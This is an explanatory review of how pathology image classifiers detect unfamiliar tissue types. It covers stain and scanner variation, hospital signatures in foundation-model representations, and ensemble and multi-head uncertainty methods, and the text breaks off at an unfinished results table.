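# Detecting unseen tissue types and staining variation in computational pathology

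## What counts as an unfamiliar slide?

Computational pathology uses software to analyze digital scans of microscope slides of tissue. Much of this software consists of classifiers, which assign each image one label from a list that their developers fixed before training. Novelty detection, usually called out-of-distribution detection in machine learning, aims to identify images that no label on the list fits, so that a pathologist can read them instead. This is difficult in pathology because a slide can look different from the training slides for reasons unrelated to disease.

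### From specimen to prediction

A slide begins as a piece of tissue from a biopsy or an operation. Laboratory staff fix it chemically, remove the water, embed it in paraffin and cut sections typically 4–5 μm thick (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*). The routine stain, hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), turns cell nuclei blue-purple and the surrounding cytoplasm pink. Immunohistochemistry (IHC) colors one chosen protein. A scanner then produces a whole-slide image, often more than 100,000 pixels in both width and height. Its colors depend on the staining protocol, the batch of dye and the scanning conditions as well as on the tissue.

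An image of that size is too large for most networks to process in one piece, so software finds the tissue and cuts it into patches. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, used patches of 512 by 512 pixels. A slide of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels could hold about 38,000 of these, including blank glass. A network converts each patch into a list of numbers called its representation, and a further step combines the patches into one prediction for the slide.

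Developers usually train that further step by multiple instance learning, which needs only one label per slide. The model learns how much weight to give each patch. Sáez-Maldonado, García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection* that this spares experts much of the annotation work.

The patch representations now often come from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features of tissue from vast numbers of unlabeled images. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* describes how developers use those features as input to a second model, which they train for a particular task such as grading a tumor.

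At the end of the chain the classifier computes a raw score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities, commonly with the softmax function:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The K probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows. For example, a model might have labels for only the two most common subtypes of non-small cell lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. If a typical adenocarcinoma slide scores 5 for the first label and 3 for the second, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. A slide of small-cell carcinoma, a different lung cancer for which the model has no label, might score much lower, at −3 and −5. The difference between the scores is still 2, so the probabilities are again 88% and 12%. The model therefore labels the slide adenocarcinoma, with the same probability as for the typical adenocarcinoma slide.

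The same thing happens with real slides. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a clinic in which slides of non-cancerous lung tissue reach a subtyping model by mistake. They found that the unmodified models could label these slides as one of the two cancer subtypes. Vanderbilt Health, where some of the researchers work, compares this to a network trained only on African mammals, which may confidently label a South American jaguar a leopard.

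Adding an extra label, "other", would require training examples of everything that might turn up, and Kahya and colleagues note that nobody can anticipate every kind of unfamiliar input. Most detectors therefore learn from familiar slides alone. They compute a novelty score, which is higher for less familiar slides, and flag every slide whose score passes a threshold.

### New tissue and new appearance

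The literature distinguishes two ways a slide can differ from the training data. One is semantic shift, where the slide contains a category that the training labels did not include. For example, in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) trained models to tell normal lymph node tissue from breast cancer metastases. They then tested the models on lymph nodes containing lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells that neither label describes correctly.

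*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the distribution of labels given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, scanning the glass slide with the breast metastasis on another manufacturer's machine may change the pinks and purples and sharpen or blur the edges, but the correct label is still "breast metastasis".

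*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats unseen classes and changes in image appearance as independent kinds of shift. A single slide can show both, such as a lymphoma slide from a hospital with a different scanner. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a new disease nearly always changes the image too. A detector that measures only how unusual an image looks will therefore tend to respond to both a lymphoma and a new scanner.

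Researchers disagree about whether a detector should respond to a change of scanner. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticized earlier benchmarks for either leaving out covariate-shifted images or counting them as novel, although the aim of machine learning is to generalize beyond the training data. In one of their benchmarks, a model learns to recognize COVID-19 from chest X-rays held in a single image bank in the Valencia region. Chest X-rays from two other sources count as familiar, even though they come from different hospitals and machines, while bone X-rays and CT scans count as unfamiliar.

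In *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024) applied the argument to pathology and made it more precise. They argued that a detector should always flag semantic shift, because the model cannot handle it, but should flag a covariate-shifted slide only when the model gets that slide wrong. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner and the classifier still labels 95 of every 100 slides correctly. By this criterion, the detector should flag only the other five. A detector that flags every slide from the new scanner would send all 100 to a pathologist and discard 95 correct predictions, so the model's ability to handle new scanners would go unused.

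They therefore altered the color and sharpness of familiar images and added artifacts, then measured how closely low confidence matched wrong answers. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is near 100% when the wrong answers have the lowest confidence and zero when confidence and error are unrelated. Most of the detectors that did best on this task were not the ones that did best on new tissue.

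The argument is sound as a standard for judging detectors, but it is harder to apply when building one. A researcher with an answer key knows which five slides the model got wrong, but a detector has to predict this without the answers. Detecting the shift itself can also be useful. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of a vision system deployed at night, and argues that it needs a detector for covariate shift because its performance could well degrade even though the objects are familiar. The two positions are compatible if they concern different decisions. Unusual color alone is a weak reason to withhold one prediction, but a jump in novelty scores across a week's slides is a good reason to recheck the model's accuracy.

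### Novelty depends on the label list

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built on everyday photographs, defines an image as out of distribution if its true label is not among the task's labels. By this definition, whether a tissue is unfamiliar depends on the model's task. A colon adenocarcinoma is unfamiliar to the lung model above, whose two labels are both lung cancers, and Kahya and colleagues count it as a case to flag. It is not out of distribution for a model that only separates tumor from normal tissue, because "tumor" is its correct label.

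In *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020) trained a model of this second kind to find breast adenocarcinoma in lymph nodes, then tested it on two other sets of nodes. They counted nodes with adenocarcinoma from the colon as familiar, because the same cancer type can spread to lymph nodes from several organs, and nodes with squamous cell carcinoma from the head and neck as an unseen class.

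Treating squamous carcinoma as unfamiliar is questionable under a strict reading of the label list, since it is also a tumor, and the results support this doubt. The standard network reached 89.3% accuracy on the supposedly new squamous set but only 79.0% on the supposedly familiar colon set. Thagaard and colleagues had a clinical reason for their choice, because a pathologist looking for breast metastases would want to know about a squamous carcinoma. But that reason defines novelty by the pathologist's list of categories, which is longer than the model's.

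A similar disagreement concerns prostate biopsies that contain a fragment of colon, which can happen because the organs are next to each other. Linmans and co-workers treated such biopsies as unfamiliar in a 2023 study. Oh and colleagues object that the fragment does not necessarily change the correct label for the prostate tissue, so the case is closer to covariate shift. They accept that the shift is semantic when the finding would change the patient's treatment.

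It can also be unclear whether a slide with a different stain counts as unfamiliar. Kahya and colleagues say their detector for an H&E model should reject IHC slides, which they call "very far" cases, but they also give IHC as an example of covariate shift within one diagnostic category. Rejecting these slides makes sense if the developers never tested the model on IHC. However, that is a rule about how the model may be used, and a detector's success at rejecting IHC slides is not evidence that it can recognize a new disease.

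### Near cases, far cases and held-out classes

Unfamiliar tissue also varies in how closely it resembles familiar tissue. For their lung model, Kahya and colleagues class glioblastoma (a brain tumor), melanoma and cancer of the uterine lining as far cases. They class adenocarcinomas of the breast, colon and pancreas as near cases, because these share the glandular structure of lung adenocarcinoma. Inflammation and scarring in the lung that mimic cancer, and rare lung tumors such as small-cell carcinoma, are closer still. This closest group probably matters most in a clinic, since a lung model is more likely to receive a slide of an unusual lung condition than a brain slide.

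The definitions of "near" and "far" vary between studies. Zhang and colleagues sort their photographs partly by content and partly by how badly existing detectors perform on them. The second method guarantees the finding that near cases are harder, because it uses poor detector performance to classify them as near.

A common way to obtain unfamiliar tissue is the held-out class test, in which researchers remove a category from training and then check whether the detector flags it. Oh and colleagues did this with two public H&E collections. From one with nine colorectal tissue types, they left out three at a time, in three rounds. From the other, with eight kinds of benign and malignant breast tumor, they left out two at a time, in four rounds. Fat and empty background are easy to flag when left out, but muscle and the connective tissue around a tumor are both fibrous, so either one is difficult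 to recognize as new when the other remains in training. Since the familiar and unfamiliar images come from the same collection, the detector is less likely to separate them by differences between laboratories.

A model cannot generalize to a label it cannot produce, so one reviewer of Oh and colleagues had a weak case in objecting that leaving out classes looked more like a test of generalization than of novelty. A more serious problem is that a tumor type removed from the labeled training set may still have appeared in thousands of the slides used to pretrain the underlying foundation model. The tumor is then "held out" only in the sense that the classifier was not trained on its label.

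### AUROC and FPR95

The results often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar slide receives a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Calculating the AUROC doesn't require choosing a score above which a slide counts as unfamiliar.

An invented example shows the calculation. Five familiar slides have novelty scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70. Five unfamiliar slides have the scores in the table.

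| Score of the unfamiliar slide | Familiar slides with a lower score |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 5 |

Pairing each of the 5 unfamiliar slides with each of the 5 familiar ones gives 25 pairs. The unfamiliar slide has the higher score in 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 84%. A tie would count as half a pair.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures the detector at a single threshold. The threshold is set so that 95% of familiar slides pass, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar slides that also pass, so lower is better. With only five familiar slides, all five have to pass, which puts the threshold just above 0.70. The unfamiliar slides at 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60 pass too, so FPR95 is 60%. One odd familiar slide accounts for much of that. If it had scored 0.40 instead of 0.70, FPR95 would have dropped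 to 20%, while the AUROC would have risen only from 84% to 92%.

Yang and colleagues define FPR95 this way. In the OpenOOD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues instead treat the unfamiliar images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. On the ten slides above, the detector would have to catch all five unfamiliar ones. FPR95 would then be 40% instead of 60%, so figures from the two conventions are not comparable.

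Real results show the same gap between AUROC and FPR95. When Kahya and colleagues tested their detector on whole-slide representations, it distinguished cancer of the uterine lining from lung cancer with a high AUROC of 93.7%. But the FPR95 was 37.7%, so a threshold that accepted 95% of the lung cancers also accepted more than a third of the uterine cancers. The detector did better on colon adenocarcinoma from the same source, with an AUROC of 98.7% and an FPR95 of 6.4%, even though this was nominally the nearer and harder case.

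## How much do stains and scanners alter what a model sees?

Two laboratories can stain neighboring sections of the same tumor and produce images in visibly different colors. Part of the difference arises before staining and part after the slide leaves the laboratory bench.

### Where the variation arises

Laboratories usually fix tissue in formaldehyde, which links its proteins together and stops decay. According to *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), too little fixation distorts the shapes of cells. Nuclei overlap and detail disappears if a tissue section is too thick, and a section that is too thin may lose its structure.

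The *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* reports that hematoxylin and eosin often arrive as pre-diluted solutions, which temperature and storage time can degrade. Pathologists also differ in how much of each dye they prefer. Staining varies even within a single laboratory. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* describes an experiment by Gray and colleagues in which the ratio of hematoxylin to eosin differed by 0.47% on average between slides stained on the same day, but by 8.32% between slides stained on different days. Automated staining machines reduce this variation but don't eliminate it.

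The scanner then changes the image further. Its lens limits how fine a detail the image can show, and one scanner advertised as 40× may record 0.25 μm of tissue per pixel while another records 0.5 μm. Some scanners photograph the slide in squares and stitch them together, which can leave seams or cut a cell in two. Compression, often in the JPEG format, discards some detail to save space. Color also varies between scanners. In an example from *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning*, one set of slides came out pinkish on an Aperio scanner and more purple on a Hamamatsu.

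### From dye to pixel value

The Beer-Lambert law links the amount of dye to the brightness of a pixel. *Modeling and simulation of diffusion and reaction processes during the staining* gives it as

I = I₀ · exp(−ε · c · h)

where I₀ is the light that enters the tissue, I the light that leaves it, c the concentration of bound dye, h the thickness of the section, and ε a constant for how strongly the dye absorbs that color of light. Taking the logarithm gives the optical density, OD = −ln(I/I₀) = ε · c · h, which rises in proportion to the dye.

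Suppose clear glass has a pixel value of 255 in the green channel and a laboratory's slides start to take up 20% more dye.

| Part of the image | Optical density | Pixel value | Pixel value with 20% more dye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 0.10 | 231 | 226 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 127 | 110 |
| Dark | 2.00 | 35 | 23 |

The extra dye darkens the medium pixel by 17 units and the pale one by only 5, so it changes the image's contrast as well as its overall brightness. A section 20% thicker with the same concentration of dye would produce the same numbers, as would a nucleus that holds more DNA and so binds more hematoxylin. A single pixel value is therefore not enough to distinguish these causes, which matters because pathologists use dark nuclei as one sign of cancer.

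Each dye absorbs red, green and blue light in its own proportions, called its stain vector. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) describes each pixel's optical density in these three color channels as the amount of hematoxylin times its vector, plus the amount of eosin times its vector, plus a small remainder. In this description, longer staining mainly raises the amounts, while a scanner with different color processing can make the vectors appear to change.

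### Hospital signatures in public data

Neural networks readily pick up these differences. Much pathology software was trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict which institution had submitted a slide. The average AUROC ranged from 96.4% for squamous lung cancer to 99.8% for clear cell kidney cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 62.3%, so differences between patient populations explain little of this accuracy. After stain normalization, which adjusts slides toward a common color, the average was still above 85% for every cancer.

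A model can use the hospital as a shortcut whenever labels correlate with hospitals. Howard and colleagues tested predictions of 58 patient and tumor characteristics, once with slides from each hospital in both the training and test data, as is usual, and once with each hospital confined to one or the other. Of the 56 characteristics that the networks could predict in the usual setup, 20 were no longer significantly detectable when hospitals were kept separate. The AUROC for the genetic ancestry of breast cancer patients fell from 79.8% to 50.7%, about chance. Predictions of tumor grade barely changed, so the shortcut seems to matter most where the tissue itself offers little evidence.

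Networks also encode a slide's hospital without being trained to. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) trained a small classifier to predict the hospital from the features of two networks with the same architecture, one trained on everyday photographs and the other trained to classify cancers in TCGA. Among the 24 institutions that had contributed the most slides, accuracy was 70% with the photograph network's features and 86% with the cancer network's. The gap persisted within every cancer type, so learning to diagnose TCGA slides had apparently made the hospital easier to predict.

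Of the 141 institutions the same study counted, 57 had supplied only one type of cancer. A researcher who holds out a tumor type from TCGA to test a detector may therefore also remove several hospitals, and the detector could then flag the "new" tumor by its stain.

### The robustness index

Foundation models learn from far more varied slides, but their representations can still carry the hospital signature. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of them on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five centers. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar representations and compared how many showed the same cancer with how many came from the same center. Only one model, Virchow2, had more same-cancer than same-center patches, with a ratio of 1.2.

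They also traced the errors of a simple classifier that labels each patch by its nearest neighbors. If the medical center had no influence, the neighbors responsible for a wrong label would come from the same center as the patch about 20% of the time. For the Phikon-v2 model, the closest of these neighbors came from the same center in more than 95% of cases.

The ratio has a weakness, because a neighbor that shares both the cancer and the center counts on both sides. Kömen and colleagues left such neighbors out when they built PathoROB, the benchmark behind *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026). It covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centers. Their robustness index is

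RI = SO / (SO + OS)

where SO is the number of neighbors with the same biology from another center, and OS the number with other biology from the same center. Suppose the 11 nearest neighbors of a tumor patch include six tumor patches from its own hospital, three tumor patches from elsewhere, one normal patch from its own hospital and one normal patch from elsewhere. Only the three and the one count, which gives 3/4, or 0.75. The published index adds up the counts over all patches before dividing. A model whose neighborhoods followed biology alone would score 1.

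None of the 20 foundation models did. Their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarized the work before its journal publication. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692).

PathoROB also measures how much hospital differences harm diagnosis. Researchers train a simple classifier on a model's representations, repeating this as hospital and diagnosis become more correlated in the training data. At the extreme, the hospital alone predicts the diagnosis in the training data, and a classifier that has learned this misclassifies tumors from hospitals it associates with normal tissue. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) ran this test on 20 patch-level models in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. Models with a higher robustness index tended to keep more of their performance, with rank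 correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 on hospitals represented in training.

To correct for stain and scanner differences after the fact, Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalization of the images with batch correction, a statistical adjustment that removes average differences between hospitals from the representations. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the combination helped but could not eliminate the loss of performance across medical centers.

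### What a low score means

An average over several datasets hides how bad the worst cases are. The figures below, from Grisi and colleagues, are for Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides that show either breast cancer metastases or normal tissue. Accuracy is balanced, so each class counts equally. The last column gives the share of patches that are at least as close to the other tissue type from their own hospital as to their own tissue type from other hospitals.

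| Model | Accuracy for tumor or normal | Accuracy for hospital | Robustness index | Patches at least as close to the other tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 12.9% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | 93.2% |
| DINOv2-B (everyday photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 34.5% |

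Phikon-v2 has an index close to zero and still separates tumor from normal tissue with 95.4% accuracy. Its representation contains the diagnosis, but the distance between patches depends more on which hospital they came from. Twelve of the 20 pathology models scored lower on the index than DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs, although DINOv2-B was the worst at recognizing tumor.

The index rests on less data than it appears to. On Camelyon most patches have no informative neighbor among their nearest 11, so only 10% to 46% of patches contribute, depending on the model. Grisi and colleagues therefore proposed a margin that exists for every patch. It compares the average distance to the five nearest SO patches with the average distance to the five nearest OS patches:

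margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

A negative margin means that the hospital a patch came from affects the model's representation of it more than the biology does. All 20 models had some such patches, including the models with the best averages.

Results from *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the scanner may be the cause. The Camelyon slides came from five Dutch centers, three of which used the same type of scanner. In the representations of Phikon-v2, patches from those three centers formed a single cluster, while the two centers with other scanners each formed their own. When the researchers grouped the patches by similarity alone, the groups partly matched the centers but did not match the diagnosis at all.

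The deficit has shrunk during 2026, though many detectors still use older models. Filiot and colleagues trained ten models further, raising their average index from 0.72 to 0.87 with no loss in overall performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) brought most of its seven models to about 0.9 by training them to give matching representations to the same tissue under different stains and scanners. Alber, Milbich and colleagues (2026) report in *Atlas 2* an index of 0.94 on Camelyon for their new model, which they trained on 5.5 million slides.

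### A test on soft tissue tumors

The robustness index describes representations, while *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a difficult diagnosis. The study compared six foundation models with a conventional network on 14 types of soft tissue tumor, comprising sarcomas and lesions that resemble them. The researchers trained all the classifiers on 835 slides that a specialist laboratory in one London hospital group had stained and scanned on an Aperio machine. They then tested them on 280 slides from the same laboratory and 813 slides that 74 institutions had stained.

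| Model | Same laboratory | Many laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| ResNet50 (conventional) | 82.1% | 46.6% |

Averaged over the 14 tumor types, accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points for the best models, the range that Chai and colleagues emphasize, but by more than 17 points for two foundation models and more than 35 for the conventional network. The two sets of slides came from different patients, so some of the fall may reflect harder cases.

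Adding 121 slides from other laboratories to the training data recovered part of the lost performance. The improvement was statistically significant for UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5, Path Foundation and ResNet50, but not for Virchow, TITAN or PRISM, which had lost less. Performance improved on nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma, two diagnoses on which the models had done especially badly. Three models became slightly worse on slides from the home laboratory. The training set also grew by 14%, so the new stains may not account for all of the improvement, but adding 121 slides is little work for a hospital that wants to adopt such a model.

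### Stain or scanner?

Chai and colleagues call scanner variation a dominant source of lost performance. The fall in the table cannot be evidence for this, because an Aperio machine scanned both sets of test slides. They support the claim with other experiments, including one in which they cut 30 consecutive sections from a single tumor of each type, sent them to 30 hospitals for staining, and scanned the returned slides on three machines. The stain vectors grouped mainly by scanner and much less by hospital. But stain vectors describe the hue of each dye, not its amount, and differences in staining time would mostly affect the amount.

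In another experiment, they trained classifiers on slides from one of the three scanners, using eight cases per diagnosis, and tested them on Aperio slides. Accuracy dropped noticeably for CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and ResNet50 when the training slides came from a different scanner. TITAN and UNI-v2 lost little accuracy.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* suggests instead that stains matter more than scanners. It uses a collection in which 13 staining protocols and seven scanners appear in every combination. Before any further training, the seven models had to find the matching patch among 256 candidates. They succeeded in 75% to 98% of cases when only the scanner differed, and in 56% to 83% when only the stain differed. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of stain. A laboratory can't easily stain one section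 13 times, so the stain pairs show adjacent sections with slightly different cells, while the scanner pairs show the same section. Which factor is larger probably depends on the protocols and machines, and neither study supports a general ranking.

### Are whole-slide models safer?

TITAN and PRISM produce one representation for an entire slide, an approach Chai and colleagues regard as especially robust. TITAN exceeded 75% accuracy with only one training case per diagnosis. In their two-dimensional map of TITAN's representations, the slides grouped by diagnosis, with little separation by scanner and none by the hospital that stained them.

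This result is much more favorable than the one from PathoROB, which tested models that work on patches. However, the map shows slides from the 30-hospital experiment, in which every slide of a given diagnosis comes from the same block of tissue. Slides could group together because they show the same patient's tumor, even if the model would not group two patients with the same disease. PathoROB avoids this by excluding neighbors from each patch's own slide.

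Grisi and colleagues tested whole-slide models more strictly, on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centers. A classifier could identify the center almost perfectly from the output of any of the four models, which included TITAN and PRISM. Only PRISM had a positive median margin. When hospital and diagnosis were correlated in training, TITAN lost 18.9% of its above-chance performance and PRISM lost 7.8%. The two studies can both be right about TITAN, because it may diagnose well across laboratories when its training data are balanced and still encode information about the hospital that a classifier will use when they are not.

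### Why this matters for distances

A classifier can learn to ignore differences between hospitals because its training labels show which differences matter. A novelty score based on distance in the representation lacks this information unless its designers supply it. Suppose a representation has two directions, one for tissue and one for hospital. A familiar tumor from a new hospital differs from the training slides only along the hospital direction, by 4 units. An unseen tumor from the training hospital differs only along the tissue direction, by 3 units. Plain distance therefore ranks the familiar tumor as more novel. If further training shrank distances along the hospital direction to a quarter of their size, the familiar tumor would be 1 unit away, and the unseen tumor would correctly rank as more novel.

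A high robustness index makes such mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. Researchers compute it from tissue classes they already labeled, and an unseen tumor belongs to none of them. Training that pulls different stains together might also pull together two subtly different tissues. A slight sign of this appears in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, where the share of TCGA neighbors with the same cancer type fell by one to three percentage points in every model.

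## Do ensembles notice a tumor type left out of training?

Many early novelty detectors in pathology compared several predictions for the same image, rather than measuring distance, and took disagreement as a sign that the image was unfamiliar. Training pushes networks toward the same answers on the training slides, but not on a disease absent from those slides. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups tested whether this disagreement was enough to detect an unseen tumor type.

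### Where the different predictions come from

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture that developers train separately on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights, so each ends up with slightly different internal features. At test time all M networks process the patch, and the software averages the probabilities they assign to each label k:

p(k) = [p₁(k) + p₂(k) + … + p_M(k)] / M

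Five networks are a common choice. They need about five times as much computing as one network, both in training and in use.

Monte Carlo dropout gets its variation from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one. Developers normally disable it once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same patch through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures uncertainty.

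The position of dropout in the network affects how much the passes can differ. Thagaard and colleagues ran 50 passes with dropout only immediately before the final layer, so every pass used the same features of the patch and differed only in how it turned them into a label. Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*, applied dropout after every block of layers, so the features could also change between passes.

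In 2020, Linmans and colleagues proposed a multi-head network as an alternative that needs less computation than an ensemble. One shared body extracts features from the patch, and several output sections, called heads, each make their own prediction from those features. Developers train the whole network at once, and a single pass produces all the predictions.

### Entropy and mutual information

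The software then has to turn several predictions into one novelty score. The most common choice is predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread over the labels:

H(p) = −Σ p(k) · log₂ p(k)

With two labels, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one label has all the probability, to 1 bit, when each has half. It is high if every network is unsure, and equally high if the networks are sure of opposite answers. Mutual information separates these two situations by subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks:

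MI = H(average prediction) − average of H(individual predictions)

The remaining entropy, the mutual information, comes from disagreement among the networks. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026) call it model uncertainty and call the subtracted part data uncertainty. They show that mutual information is zero only when all the networks give identical probabilities.

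Suppose an ensemble of ten networks estimates the probability that a patch shows tumor rather than normal tissue.

| Probability of "tumor" | Average probability | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the networks | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Five give 0.99 and five give 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| All ten give 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

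The first row might be a blurred patch, or one that is half tumor and half normal tissue. The second row is the response researchers hope for when a patch shows an unseen disease. But an unseen tumor can just as well produce the third row. If all ten networks have learned that large, dark, irregular nuclei mean "tumor", and the unseen tumor has such nuclei, they will all give it a tumor probability of 0.99. Both scores are then the same as for a typical familiar tumor, so no threshold can separate the unseen tumor from the familiar one. Adding more networks doesn't help if they learn the same rule from the same labels.

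Even partial disagreement can raise the score. If four of five networks give 0.99 and the fifth gives 0.60, the entropy is 0.43 bits, about five times the value in the third row, and the mutual information is 0.17 bits.

Thagaard and colleagues instead used the highest averaged probability as the confidence and treated low confidence as the sign of novelty. In a model with two labels, this ranks patches in the same order as predictive entropy, because both depend only on how far the average is from 50%.

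### An unseen carcinoma that looks like the familiar one

The experiment by Thagaard and colleagues came close to the third row. They trained and tuned their networks to find breast adenocarcinoma in lymph nodes, using 372 slides from six hospitals. The unseen class was the tumor regions on 20 slides of head and neck squamous cell carcinoma. For the familiar class, they used 135 slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at a hospital that had supplied no training data.

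They compared a standard network with a five-member ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a training method called mixup. Mixup blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

new image = λ · image A + (1 − λ) · image B

new label = λ · label A + (1 − λ) · label B

For example, a blend of 70% tumor patch and 30% normal patch gets the label "70% tumor". The network learns to give intermediate probabilities to images between the classes, where an ordinary network might jump from near 0 to near 1.

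| Method | AUROC, all squamous tumors | FPR95, all squamous tumors | AUROC, well-differentiated only | FPR95, well-differentiated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 64.1% | 97.6% | 70.6% | 90.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 59.8% | 99.3% | 67.5% | 84.8% |
| Ensemble of five | 73.2% | 92.6% | 81.6% | 71.1% |
| Mixup | 86.3% | 47.5% | 86.5% | 44.6% |

FPR95 here probably follows the OpenOOD convention, which treats the unfamiliar images as the positives. Thagaard and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a detector that guesses equals the share of positives in the test. When they kept only a few of the squamous slides, this area fell from 46.2% to 7.4% for the ensemble, even though the AUROC rose. That makes sense only if the squamous patches are the positives. On this reading, an ensemble set to catch 95% of the squamous patches also flags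 92.6% of the familiar ones. Flagging 95% of all patches at random would do about as well.

Well-differentiated tumors keep many features of the tissue they arose from, so squamous carcinoma looks less like adenocarcinoma when it is well differentiated. The ensemble's AUROC rose by more than eight points when the unseen class contained only well-differentiated squamous tumors, but these came from just five slides, so one unusual patient could change the result noticeably. Thagaard and colleagues concluded that the other squamous tumors were too similar to adenocarcinoma to count as out of distribution. They advised against expecting the methods of the time to flag new abnormalities.

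The networks detected the tumor but could not identify it as a new type. The ensemble gave a random squamous patch a higher tumor probability than a random normal patch 96.3% of the time. A pathologist using the software to search for metastases would therefore have been directed to most of the squamous tumor and could have recognized its type under the microscope. Failing to identify the new type would be more serious in a system that reported "breast metastasis" without a pathologist's review.

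Even the modest AUROC of 73.2% is hard to attribute to tissue alone. The squamous slides came from one hospital and the familiar slides from another, so part of the difference in scores could reflect staining or scanning. The familiar set also included normal lymph node tissue, while the unseen set contained only tumor. A score that was higher for any tumor than for normal tissue would therefore appear to detect the unseen tumor type. Thagaard and colleagues had colon adenocarcinoma slides from the same hospital as the squamous slides, and comparing those two tumors would have removed both problems.

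### Training the heads to differ

If an ensemble fails because its members have all learned the same rule, one remedy is to train them to differ. Linmans and colleagues did this in their multi-head network with what they call a meta-loss. An ordinary loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and training corrects the network in proportion. For each training image, the meta-loss directs most of this correction to the head whose prediction is already best and little to the others. With ten heads, for instance, the best might receive 95% and the other nine share the remaining 5%.

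Heads trained this way specialize over many images. One might become most accurate on densely packed tumor cells and another on small clusters among normal cells. Their predictions still agree reasonably well on familiar tissue because every head receives some correction from every image, but their specialties can lead to different predictions on unfamiliar tissue.

Linmans and colleagues trained on normal lymph nodes and breast cancer metastases and tested on lymphoma. The slides for their conference talk, *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology*, give these results, with uncertainty intervals in brackets:

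| Method | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
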